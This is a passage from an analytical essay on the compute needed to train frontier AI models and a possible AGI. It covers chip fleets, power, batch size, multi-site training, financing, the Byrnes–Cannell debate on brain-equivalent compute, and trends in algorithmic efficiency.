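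Although GPT-5's final run was relatively small, its development as a whole probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI infers from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and much less to final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

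### What a cluster can supply

The hardware method used to estimate a past run's compute can also be used to calculate how much a cluster can supply, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, close to the estimate for Grok 3. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak, though the lower precision can make training less stable.

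Utilisation can be well below 40 per cent. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) puts it at about 20 per cent for recent runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, which would halve the total. Together AI sells software and computing services marketed as more efficient, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure. If the figure is right, better software could double the compute from existing chips.

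Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The table repeats the calculation for some of the largest sites and fleets, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
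|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| Meta Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1 × 10^28 |
| All operating AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5 × 10^28 |

Colossus 1 and 2 are SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 is the largest known site by computing capacity, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. A site's capacity is an upper limit for a training run there, and most runs use less because owners rarely give all of it to one model. For example, SpaceX, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2.

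At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have repeated Grok 4's training in about eight days if it had used all its chips for the run and they had worked as one cluster. The largest known training runs therefore use far less compute than their developers control.

### Chips and electricity

A 90-day run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025. World supply is large enough for a run of that size, but it limits how long runs can keep growing fivefold a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. As long as training compute grows faster than chip supply, each record run has to use a larger share of the world's chips, run for longer or use the chips more efficiently.

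AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents. On that path, the stock would have been about 19 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold by then.

Chinese developers have a much smaller supply of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's usable supply of this memory in 2026 at 1/73 of Nvidia's. It expects the ratio to rise to 1/11 by 2028, when the lower speed of Huawei's chips will start to matter more than the shortage of memory.

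Electricity limits how many chips can run at one site. As of November 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power for computing hardware, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* compares these with San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the ranking of the top sites is uncertain.

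Local grids often cannot deliver so much power to one place. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the first Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid had too little capacity. Construction also takes time. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

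More efficient chips loosen the power limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. These rates imply that computation per watt at the leading sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

### Memory, networks and batch size

Even with enough chips and power, a cluster has to keep its chips supplied with data. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token in the forward pass, so to stay fully busy the chip has to process about 300 tokens each time it reads the parameters. Pre-training does this easily because it processes long passages at once. Reinforcement learning generates text one token at a time, so it keeps the chip busy only if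 it generates hundreds of attempts in parallel.

Large models do not fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes. An H100 has 0.08 terabytes, so at least 14 chips have to share each copy of the model and exchange intermediate results at every layer. A large run trains many copies at once on different parts of a batch and averages their gradients before the next step, so one slow chip or cable delays all the others.

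Larger clusters also fail more often. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption every half hour. GPT-4.5's engineers faced this problem too, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a remark that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance.

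There is also a limit to how much a developer can shorten a run by adding chips. Training steps happen in sequence, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. For a given model, extra chips mainly allow a larger batch, which gives a more accurate gradient and so reduces the number of steps. The benefit diminishes as the batch grows. Kaplan and colleagues described the trade-off in their 2020 scaling study with the formula

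(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S and E are the numbers of steps and tokens needed to reach a given loss. S_min and E_min are their lowest possible values, each at the batch size that minimizes it. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, where training takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. If a developer quadruples both the batch size and the number of chips from there, training takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and five times the minimum tokens. The run takes about 37 per cent less time than at the critical batch size but uses 2.5 times the compute.

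Kaplan's team estimated a critical batch size of 1 to 2 million tokens for its largest models and found that it rises as the loss falls. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 with batches of about 63 million tokens. Batch size has therefore not stopped runs from growing, and a developer can also use more chips by training a larger model. But limits on batch size make it inefficient to compress a run of fixed size into a few days.

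### Training across several sites

If one site has too few chips or too little power, a developer can connect several. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster". Google also used several clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The clusters may be close together. For example, Google has groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus, which Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes as part of a wider move towards training across buildings and campuses.

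The main difficulty is the traffic between sites. The gradient for a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 11 seconds, which could double the length of a 10-second training step. A company that owns nearby sites can lay enough fibre to keep this delay small. Over long distances, communicating less often is cheaper than laying that much fibre.

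DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does this by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then send each other the change in their parameters since the last exchange. The program averages the changes, uses the average to update a shared set of parameters, and restarts every copy from there. If the sites in the example above exchanged data every 500 steps, the delay would average about 0.02 seconds per step.

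In the DiLoCo experiments, eight workers that communicated every 500 steps performed as well as workers that communicated at every step, but the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) reduced peak traffic further by exchanging one part of the model at a time, in 4-bit numbers, while training continued. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. The chips spent 83 to 96 per cent of the time computing, and the figure was lowest when they were most widely spread.

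Besides the time spent waiting for data, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can give a worse model than the same compute would have produced at one site. Charles and colleagues found in 2025 that this loss in quality rises with the number of copies but shrinks as the model grows, which is encouraging for large runs, though the evidence still comes from small ones. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 1/8,000 of Grok 4's total. Transformer describes multi-cluster training as less efficient than training in one place but gives no figure for the loss at frontier scale.

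Spreading a training run across sites lets it draw power from several grids. It does not reduce the number of chips the run needs, and each site still needs enough chips to train a full copy of the model at a useful speed.

### Run length

Developers can also get more compute from the same cluster by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake one who started earlier.

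The limit follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a developer must release a model on a fixed date and cannot change its hardware or methods once training begins. If the effective compute available per day grows as e^(gt), where t is the start date in years, a run of length L uses total effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when L = 1/g. A limit of nine months corresponds to effective compute per day growing about 3.8-fold a year, and faster growth would shorten the best run.

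On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI has also used a limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029. Capacity at the largest site has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, while runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Together, these give 4.6-fold annual growth, close to the trend in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to build large sites faster, use more sites for each run or improve utilisation to keep up that pace.

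### Money and the share of world compute

Training costs for frontier models rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, counting only the use of the hardware during training. Buying the hardware costs much more. The New Carlisle site had cost about $35 billion when it held roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 for each. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest run in 2030 uses a $200 billion cluster. The cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

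So far, developers have been able to finance more compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing, outside investors or higher revenue.

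The leading developers can also increase their compute for a time by taking a larger share of what already exists. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI lab 0.62 million. The order of the first two is uncertain, because the 90 per cent interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. If new chips take two quarters to install instead of one, only about 12 million were operating and the five developers' share was about half.

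Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long this room for growth might last. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their combined compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

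## The argument that the code is short and training is the hard part

The limits on chips, power and money would matter much less if a better method could train AGI on a small cluster. Some researchers believe that such a method exists and that its code will be short. Others agree that the code is short but think this is why AGI needs so much compute, since a short program has to learn nearly everything during training.

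### Where the claim comes from

John Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, made a well-known version of this claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He said that the code for AGI is likely to be tens of thousands of lines long, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it, unlike a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights are missing and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He thought that their beginnings were probably already in published papers. He gave a 55 to 60 per cent chance that AGI would show "signs of life" by 2030, such as a system that learns in a recognisably human way, at the level of a toddler with a learning disability.

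Carmack's figure is a guess, because the program does not exist. The core code of existing language models is even shorter than his figure. Patel (2023), *Will scaling work?*, is an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, written as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer remarks that he could write a model's basic structure in a few hundred lines of Python.

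Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, then did it in 200 lines. The program in Karpathy (2026), *microgpt.py*, uses no outside libraries. It reads a list of names, splits them into tokens, defines a small transformer, computes the gradients, updates the parameters and generates new names. The model has 4,192 parameters and trains in about a minute on a laptop. Its loss starts at about 3.3 nats, the same as giving equal probability to the 26 letters and an end marker, and falls to about 2.4. Karpathy writes that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency".

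By the 6ND rule, training this model takes about 25,000 FLOP per token. Training Chinchilla took 17 million times as much per token, with essentially the same learning method. The number of lines in the learning method is therefore almost useless for predicting how much compute a training run will use.

### What the line count leaves out

Training a language model uses a learning rule, data and the software that runs the cluster to produce the model's weights, or parameters. Claims that the code is short concern only the learning rule, which is by far the smallest of these.

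| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| microgpt, 200 lines | 8 kilobytes |
| Carmack's AGI code, 10,000 to 100,000 lines | 0.4 to 4 megabytes |
| Human genome, 3.1 billion base pairs | 775 megabytes |
| Chinchilla's weights, 70 billion parameters | 140 gigabytes |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes |
| Llama 3's training text, 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes |

These sizes assume 40 bytes per line of code, two bits per base pair, two bytes per parameter and four bytes per token.

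The weights hold what the model has learned, and almost all of the training compute goes into finding them. Nobody could write them by hand, but anyone with the code, the data and the random numbers used in the run could in principle reproduce them. The weights therefore contain only information that was already in those inputs, and the run uses compute to extract it.

The training data supply most of the knowledge. A 200-line program trained on names can only make up names, but the same program, scaled up and trained on trillions of tokens of text, can answer questions about law or chemistry. Post-training needs more data, such as problems with checkable answers.

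Karpathy's remark about efficiency covers the cluster software, which is hard to write because it has to coordinate thousands of chips and cope with failures. This software barely changes what the model would learn with unlimited time, but it determines whether the run takes months or centuries. Carmack's estimate presumably leaves out the libraries that such software relies on, since these alone are much longer than his total.

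### Short programs with long runs

Computer science has separate measures for the length of a program and the time it takes to run. The physicist Charles Bennett combined them in 1988 in a quantity called logical depth. Let p* be the shortest program that produces some output x. The logical depth of x, with an allowance of s bits, is

depth(x) = min { T(p) : p outputs x and |p| ≤ |p*| + s }.

T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes, and |p| is its length in bits. Logical depth is the least time in which a program close to the shortest possible length can produce the output. The allowance s keeps the measure from depending on a program that is only one or two bits shorter than a much faster one.

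An object is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to compute from that description. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a very short program prints it quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because the shortest program that produces them has to contain the digits and only has to print them. A table of the best move in every chess endgame with seven pieces is probably deep. The rules of chess and a search method take up little space, but working out the table takes an enormous amount of computation.

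A long run does not prove that an output is deep. One Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, has only five states and runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. It leaves a tape about 12,000 symbols long that mostly repeats one three-symbol pattern. A slightly longer program could write the same tape in about 12,000 steps.

Training a language model is also a long run of a short program. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but another program of similar length might reach the same capability with much less compute. Many different sets of weights could count as AGI, so the program wouldn't have to produce one particular output. The code for AGI could therefore be short whether training requires 10^22 FLOP or 10^35 FLOP. Narrowing that range requires evidence about learning methods other than the length of their code.

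### Two opposite conclusions

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. In the long run, general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, did much better. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

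People who accept this lesson see short code as a sign that a method relies mainly on compute. Patel's Believer takes this view, and says that if the internet were much larger, scaling up a model written in a few hundred lines of code would have produced a human-level mind.

Patel's Believer also draws this lesson from the evolution of the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. As brains get larger from one species to the next, rodents gain fewer neurons than primates do. This suggests that primate brains have a design that scales well and that the human brain is mostly a larger version of it.

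Sutton's examples show which methods make good use of additional compute, but not how much AGI would need. They are also evidence against building in hand-written knowledge, which a new general-purpose learning algorithm would not contain. Someone could accept the whole essay and still expect a better algorithm to need far less compute than current ones.

Carmack expects something like this. His podcast bet assumed "GPUs at scale", but in a talk about his AGI start-up he said that the compute is probably not that large. He pointed out that a year of life is about a billion video frames, which would fit on a thumb drive, and that a one-year-old is already intelligent. The frames would fit only if they were heavily compressed, since a one-terabyte drive has room for about a kilobyte per frame. The amount of data a child receives also doesn't determine how much compute learning requires, because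 a learner can do any amount of computation on each frame.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, makes the most detailed case for low compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of compute and labour. He expects a different kind of algorithm, starting from random parameters, to reach human level with one-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

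That is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than GPT-3 took. Ten H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could do it in about two months. Byrnes also says the requirement is something like one consumer gaming GPU, and suggests that training on one might take many months. At the speed he uses for such a GPU, 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take more than seven years, so training on one within months would need an even more efficient algorithm.

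Byrnes does not think we can learn much about such an algorithm from current scaling laws, because different learning methods have different scaling curves. Kaplan's team, for example, found separate curves for transformers and for LSTMs, an older kind of network. Patel's Skeptic is more pessimistic. He says that fixing the shortage of training data would take a much bigger jump in efficiency than the one from LSTMs, which date from the 1990s, to transformers.

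A common objection to Byrnes is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He replies that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, may be short even though a million-dollar prize has not produced one. His reply answers the objection, but it means that a short algorithm could take decades to find. Byrnes says the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away.

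Another objection, from a commenter on the post, is that the first version of a new algorithm would be inefficient, so someone would get it to work on a very large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If so, compute could still determine who reaches AGI first, even if the final algorithm needs little of it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes had argued that this order of events is uncertain because researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A university group or a start-up might therefore find the algorithm and develop it with the hardware it already has.

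### What the brain suggests about training

Byrnes's main evidence is that the brain learns with a modest amount of computation. By Carlsmith's central estimate, it performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 for her lifetime anchor and gave the anchor little weight. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, disputes both choices, on four assumptions:

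- Human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
- People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
- Researchers will eventually find it.

He does not fully believe these assumptions but wants to show what follows from them. Companies that could afford such a run had not produced a transformative model, and Cotra had counted this against the anchor. Under these assumptions, the reason would be that nobody had the algorithm.

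Byrnes also thinks that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. She based it partly on human-made artefacts being less efficient than their natural counterparts, but Carlsmith had already converted neuron activity into the FLOP a computer would need to do the same work. She also pointed out that many models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Byrnes replies that an algorithm like the brain's would learn from about as much data as the brain does. This claim follows from his assumptions, so it is no better supported than they are.

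Byrnes himself guesses that the right factor is well below 1, because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run the brain's algorithm, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is a wasteful way to multiply two numbers. He gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop, which a programmer could replace with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Many parts of the brain may allow such shortcuts, but nobody knows whether the parts that matter most for intelligence do.

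He concludes that training has a more than 25 per cent chance of costing less than $10 million. It also need not take 30 years. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took 14 days to train on 10^23 FLOP. If a brain-like algorithm could spread its work across chips equally well, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days.

### Running AGI on one gaming computer

In his 2023 post, Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He defines human level as the ability to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, and he assumes people have had a few years after discovering the algorithm to make it efficient.

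He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons and uses the lower part of the range, 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. He then allows 1 FLOP per signal where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, because some models of how neurons process signals need only simple logical operations. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's roughly 8.3 × 10^13. He would be comfortable dividing the requirement by another 100, since a programmer would not have to simulate neurons, but he says he has no justification for that number. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though for a less demanding kind of AGI.

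Memory is a more serious problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, by comparing the part of the cortex that handles language and general knowledge with a language model. The RTX 4090 can read that much from its memory 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a commenter pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so at the new limit most of the information would have to be stored elsewhere in the computer, which the chip reads much more slowly. Byrnes nevertheless kept his original probabilities.

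The claim that training can run on similar hardware follows from the length of a human upbringing. Raising someone to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Extrapolations from language models have put this ratio of training compute to a year's work at several hundred million. Byrnes has no full explanation for the difference. Some people attribute it to lifespan. They argue that the best amount of training for a brain-sized model would be millions of years, but no animal lives that long. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer.

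### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on how the brain compares with computer hardware, objected that the brain's 10^14 operations a second are sparse. Only a small fraction of a neuron's possible connections exist, and few of those are active at any moment. A GPU reaches its advertised speed on dense grids of numbers, where it multiplies every entry, including zeros. Cannell estimates that a dense version would need at least 10^15 connections, most of them zero, updated 100 times a second. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

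The chip would also have to fetch each connection from memory before using it. Cannell estimates that running a brain with 10^14 synapses would require reading about 10^14 bytes a second, and that an RTX 4090 can read only 10^12, so one such brain would need about 100 of them. If many copies ran at once, each read could serve all of them, but this does not help a single learner that has to go through its experiences in order. Cannell expects training to require about 1,000 GPUs, mostly for their memory.

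Byrnes answers that a programmer would not have to represent every synapse. The brain may need 1,000 synapses to store one fact because 1,000 calculations use it, whereas a computer can store the fact once and look it up each time. Cannell thinks this saves memory but requires more computation, since compactly stored information usually takes more work to read. Neither can settle the matter until someone understands what groups of neurons compute.

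The dispute matters a lot for how many people could train an AGI, but much less for leading developers. At Cannell's 10^17 FLOP/s, a 32-year lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, one-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A thousand GPUs would be 1 per cent of the number in the first Colossus. If an algorithm as good as the brain's were available, several companies could run it today on either estimate.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree more deeply about why people are intelligent. Cannell argues that the capability of both brains and artificial networks depends mainly on how much computation they do while learning. He ranked 17 systems by this measure, which puts a honey bee's brain at 10^17 operations over its lifetime, a cat's at 2 × 10^21, a raven's at 2 × 10^22 and a human's at 10^25. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, falls between the raven and the human. He used this pattern to predict in 2022 that AI would match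 human intelligence between 2026 and 2032.

The pattern is suggestive, but comparing a bee with a program that plays Atari games takes a lot of judgement. GPT-4 passed Cannell's human figure in 2023, and Grok 4 used 50 times as much, yet neither could do nearly all cognitive work. Cannell had allowed for this: he said AGI might need new algorithms as well as scale. He expected researchers to find them once many teams could afford experiments of that size.

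Cannell is also sceptical that better software could need far less computation than the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the brain's software is not even 1 per cent efficient, and once suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell replies that a synapse does the work of an analogue multiplier, which takes far more energy than an on-off switch. This supports his view that the brain's hardware uses energy well, but it doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is the one that needs the least computation for doing science or writing software.

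### The gap in sample efficiency

Byrnes and Cannell also compared GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language. Byrnes roughly estimated that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as much computation as those parts do for something like a single thought. Cannell estimated that those parts learn with about a thirtieth of the computation used to train GPT-3. If both are right, GPT-3 uses less computation per thought but has to process much more data. Any large reduction in computation from a brain-like algorithm would then come mainly from sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves for each example it sees.

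Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues that AI developers have improved sample efficiency very little and have mostly widened the range of data they train on. Patel estimates that people are between a thousand and a million times more sample-efficient than AI. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four, and calls that speech rate absurdly high. At 1.4 tokens per word, this comes to 150 million tokens, and Llama 3 trained on 100,000 times as many.

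Counting words exaggerates the gap in one way, because Llama 3 learned about medicine, law and programming, which no four-year-old knows. It also leaves out what children see and touch. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, doubts that the senses explain much. He points out that people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, although they take in much less sensory data. He also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn faster, since their choices do not look especially informative.

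The brain's size offers another possible explanation. It has at least 10^14 synapses, or more than 1,000 for every parameter in Chinchilla, and larger models learn more from each token. The Chinchilla scaling law gives a limit to this effect. A model with infinitely many parameters would have no penalty for size, so its data penalty could rise to the sum of Chinchilla's two penalties:

B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β = 0.081 + 0.075 = 0.156.

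D′ is the number of tokens the infinitely large model needs to reach Chinchilla's loss. With the corrected constants, it is about 0.19 trillion, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Making the model larger can therefore reduce the data needed by at most a factor of 7.4. Patel gets a factor of about ten from the original constants.

Such savings also require compute. To match Chinchilla's loss with a quarter of the data, a model would need about a trillion parameters and 3.7 times the training FLOP. Better sample efficiency therefore reduces training compute only if the computation per example grows by a smaller factor than the data shrinks.

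The scaling law describes one training method, and a different method might make better use of a larger model's capacity. Gwern suggests that brains are extremely large networks that learn with very big updates. He expects a network trained this way to perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but to end up with a solution that applies broadly. The brain has many synapses and learns from little data, which fits this idea. The idea is still a hypothesis, and training this way would not necessarily save compute, because running a very large network takes a lot of it.

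### Whether evolution did the pre-training

Another response is that people have seen far more data than it appears. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars train on vastly more. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes those hours as fine-tuning after about two decades of pre-training on ordinary life. Patel's Believer extends the argument to evolution, calling the genome a tiny, compressed summary of hundreds of millions of years of experience. On this view, a newborn is already partly trained, so comparing it with a network that starts from random numbers is unfair.

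The size of the genome limits how much of that experience a newborn can inherit. Storing just one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, 16,000 times the genome's 775 megabytes, and most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain's wiring. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on anything like a trained model's set of weights, and people must learn most of the detail during their lifetimes.

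The limit is less strict if Byrnes is right that an adult brain stores only 10 to 100 gigabytes. The genome could then hold 1 to 8 per cent of that information, if the whole genome were available for storing it. His low estimate therefore weakens the genome argument, though it also makes it more plausible that AGI could run on a gaming computer.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points to another difference between evolution and pre-training. A brain does billions of times more learning in a lifetime than evolution does in its one step per generation. Evolution adjusts how people learn, but almost everything a person learns is lost when they die. Evolution is therefore more like adjusting a network's design and training settings than like pre-training it.

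Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares training with evolution rather than with human learning, because both training and evolution improve a system through many small steps. On this comparison, a model learns in the human sense only when it uses new information in its prompt. Buckman concedes that the sizes do not match well, since Chinchilla has more than 20 times as many parameters as the human genome has base pairs.

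The genome can still have a large effect without storing much knowledge. A few megabytes could specify a good learning rule, the wiring between brain regions and a tendency to see the world in terms of objects and other people. Experiments with video games suggest that such tendencies matter. People do much worse at a game when its designers disguise the objects so that everyday expectations no longer help. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games from nearly as little experience as people need. The program did not use deep learning, so the result does not show that a neural network could learn as fast with the same head start.

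A head start also does not explain why models need so much data to learn something new after pre-training. Someone who already knows how to program can pick up another programming language from one course. Critics of the evolution argument say a pre-trained model needs about 100 times as much new data as a person to learn such a skill. If that is right, part of the human advantage comes from the way people learn.

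Logical depth is also relevant to the genome, which is short but may have taken evolution up to 10^41 FLOP of trial and error to find, by Cotra's estimate. The genome's small size shows that a compact description of a human-level learner exists, but doesn't show how hard it was to find. Researchers could avoid repeating that search if they worked out the brain's learning rule by studying the brain. But as Byrnes acknowledges, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations built on them are still toy models.

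## How much training efficiency has improved, and where the gains came from

Developers have been reducing the compute that existing kinds of training need for more than a decade, though nobody has found the brain-like learning algorithm that Byrnes expects. According to most recent estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year, but these figures are very uncertain. Experiments suggest that much of the past gain came from two changes that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

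### Following a fixed score

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to pick a benchmark score and track how fast the least training compute any model has needed to reach it falls over time. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image classification in 2020. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

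The estimated gain from better methods depends on the target score. An early model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to save little. If the target is hard, an early model might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, and better methods seem to account for almost all of the improvement.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The second way uses models of all sizes and scores, and fits a formula that relates performance to compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

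N_eff = N × e^(gt) and D_eff = D × e^(ht).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for a newer model than for an older one with the same N and D. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula on some 230 language models, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and on a standard collection of news text. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A later recalculation with updated data gave a much wider interval, with efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

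If the central rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they warn that some innovations may help only at certain scales. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than better methods.

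### Estimates since 2025

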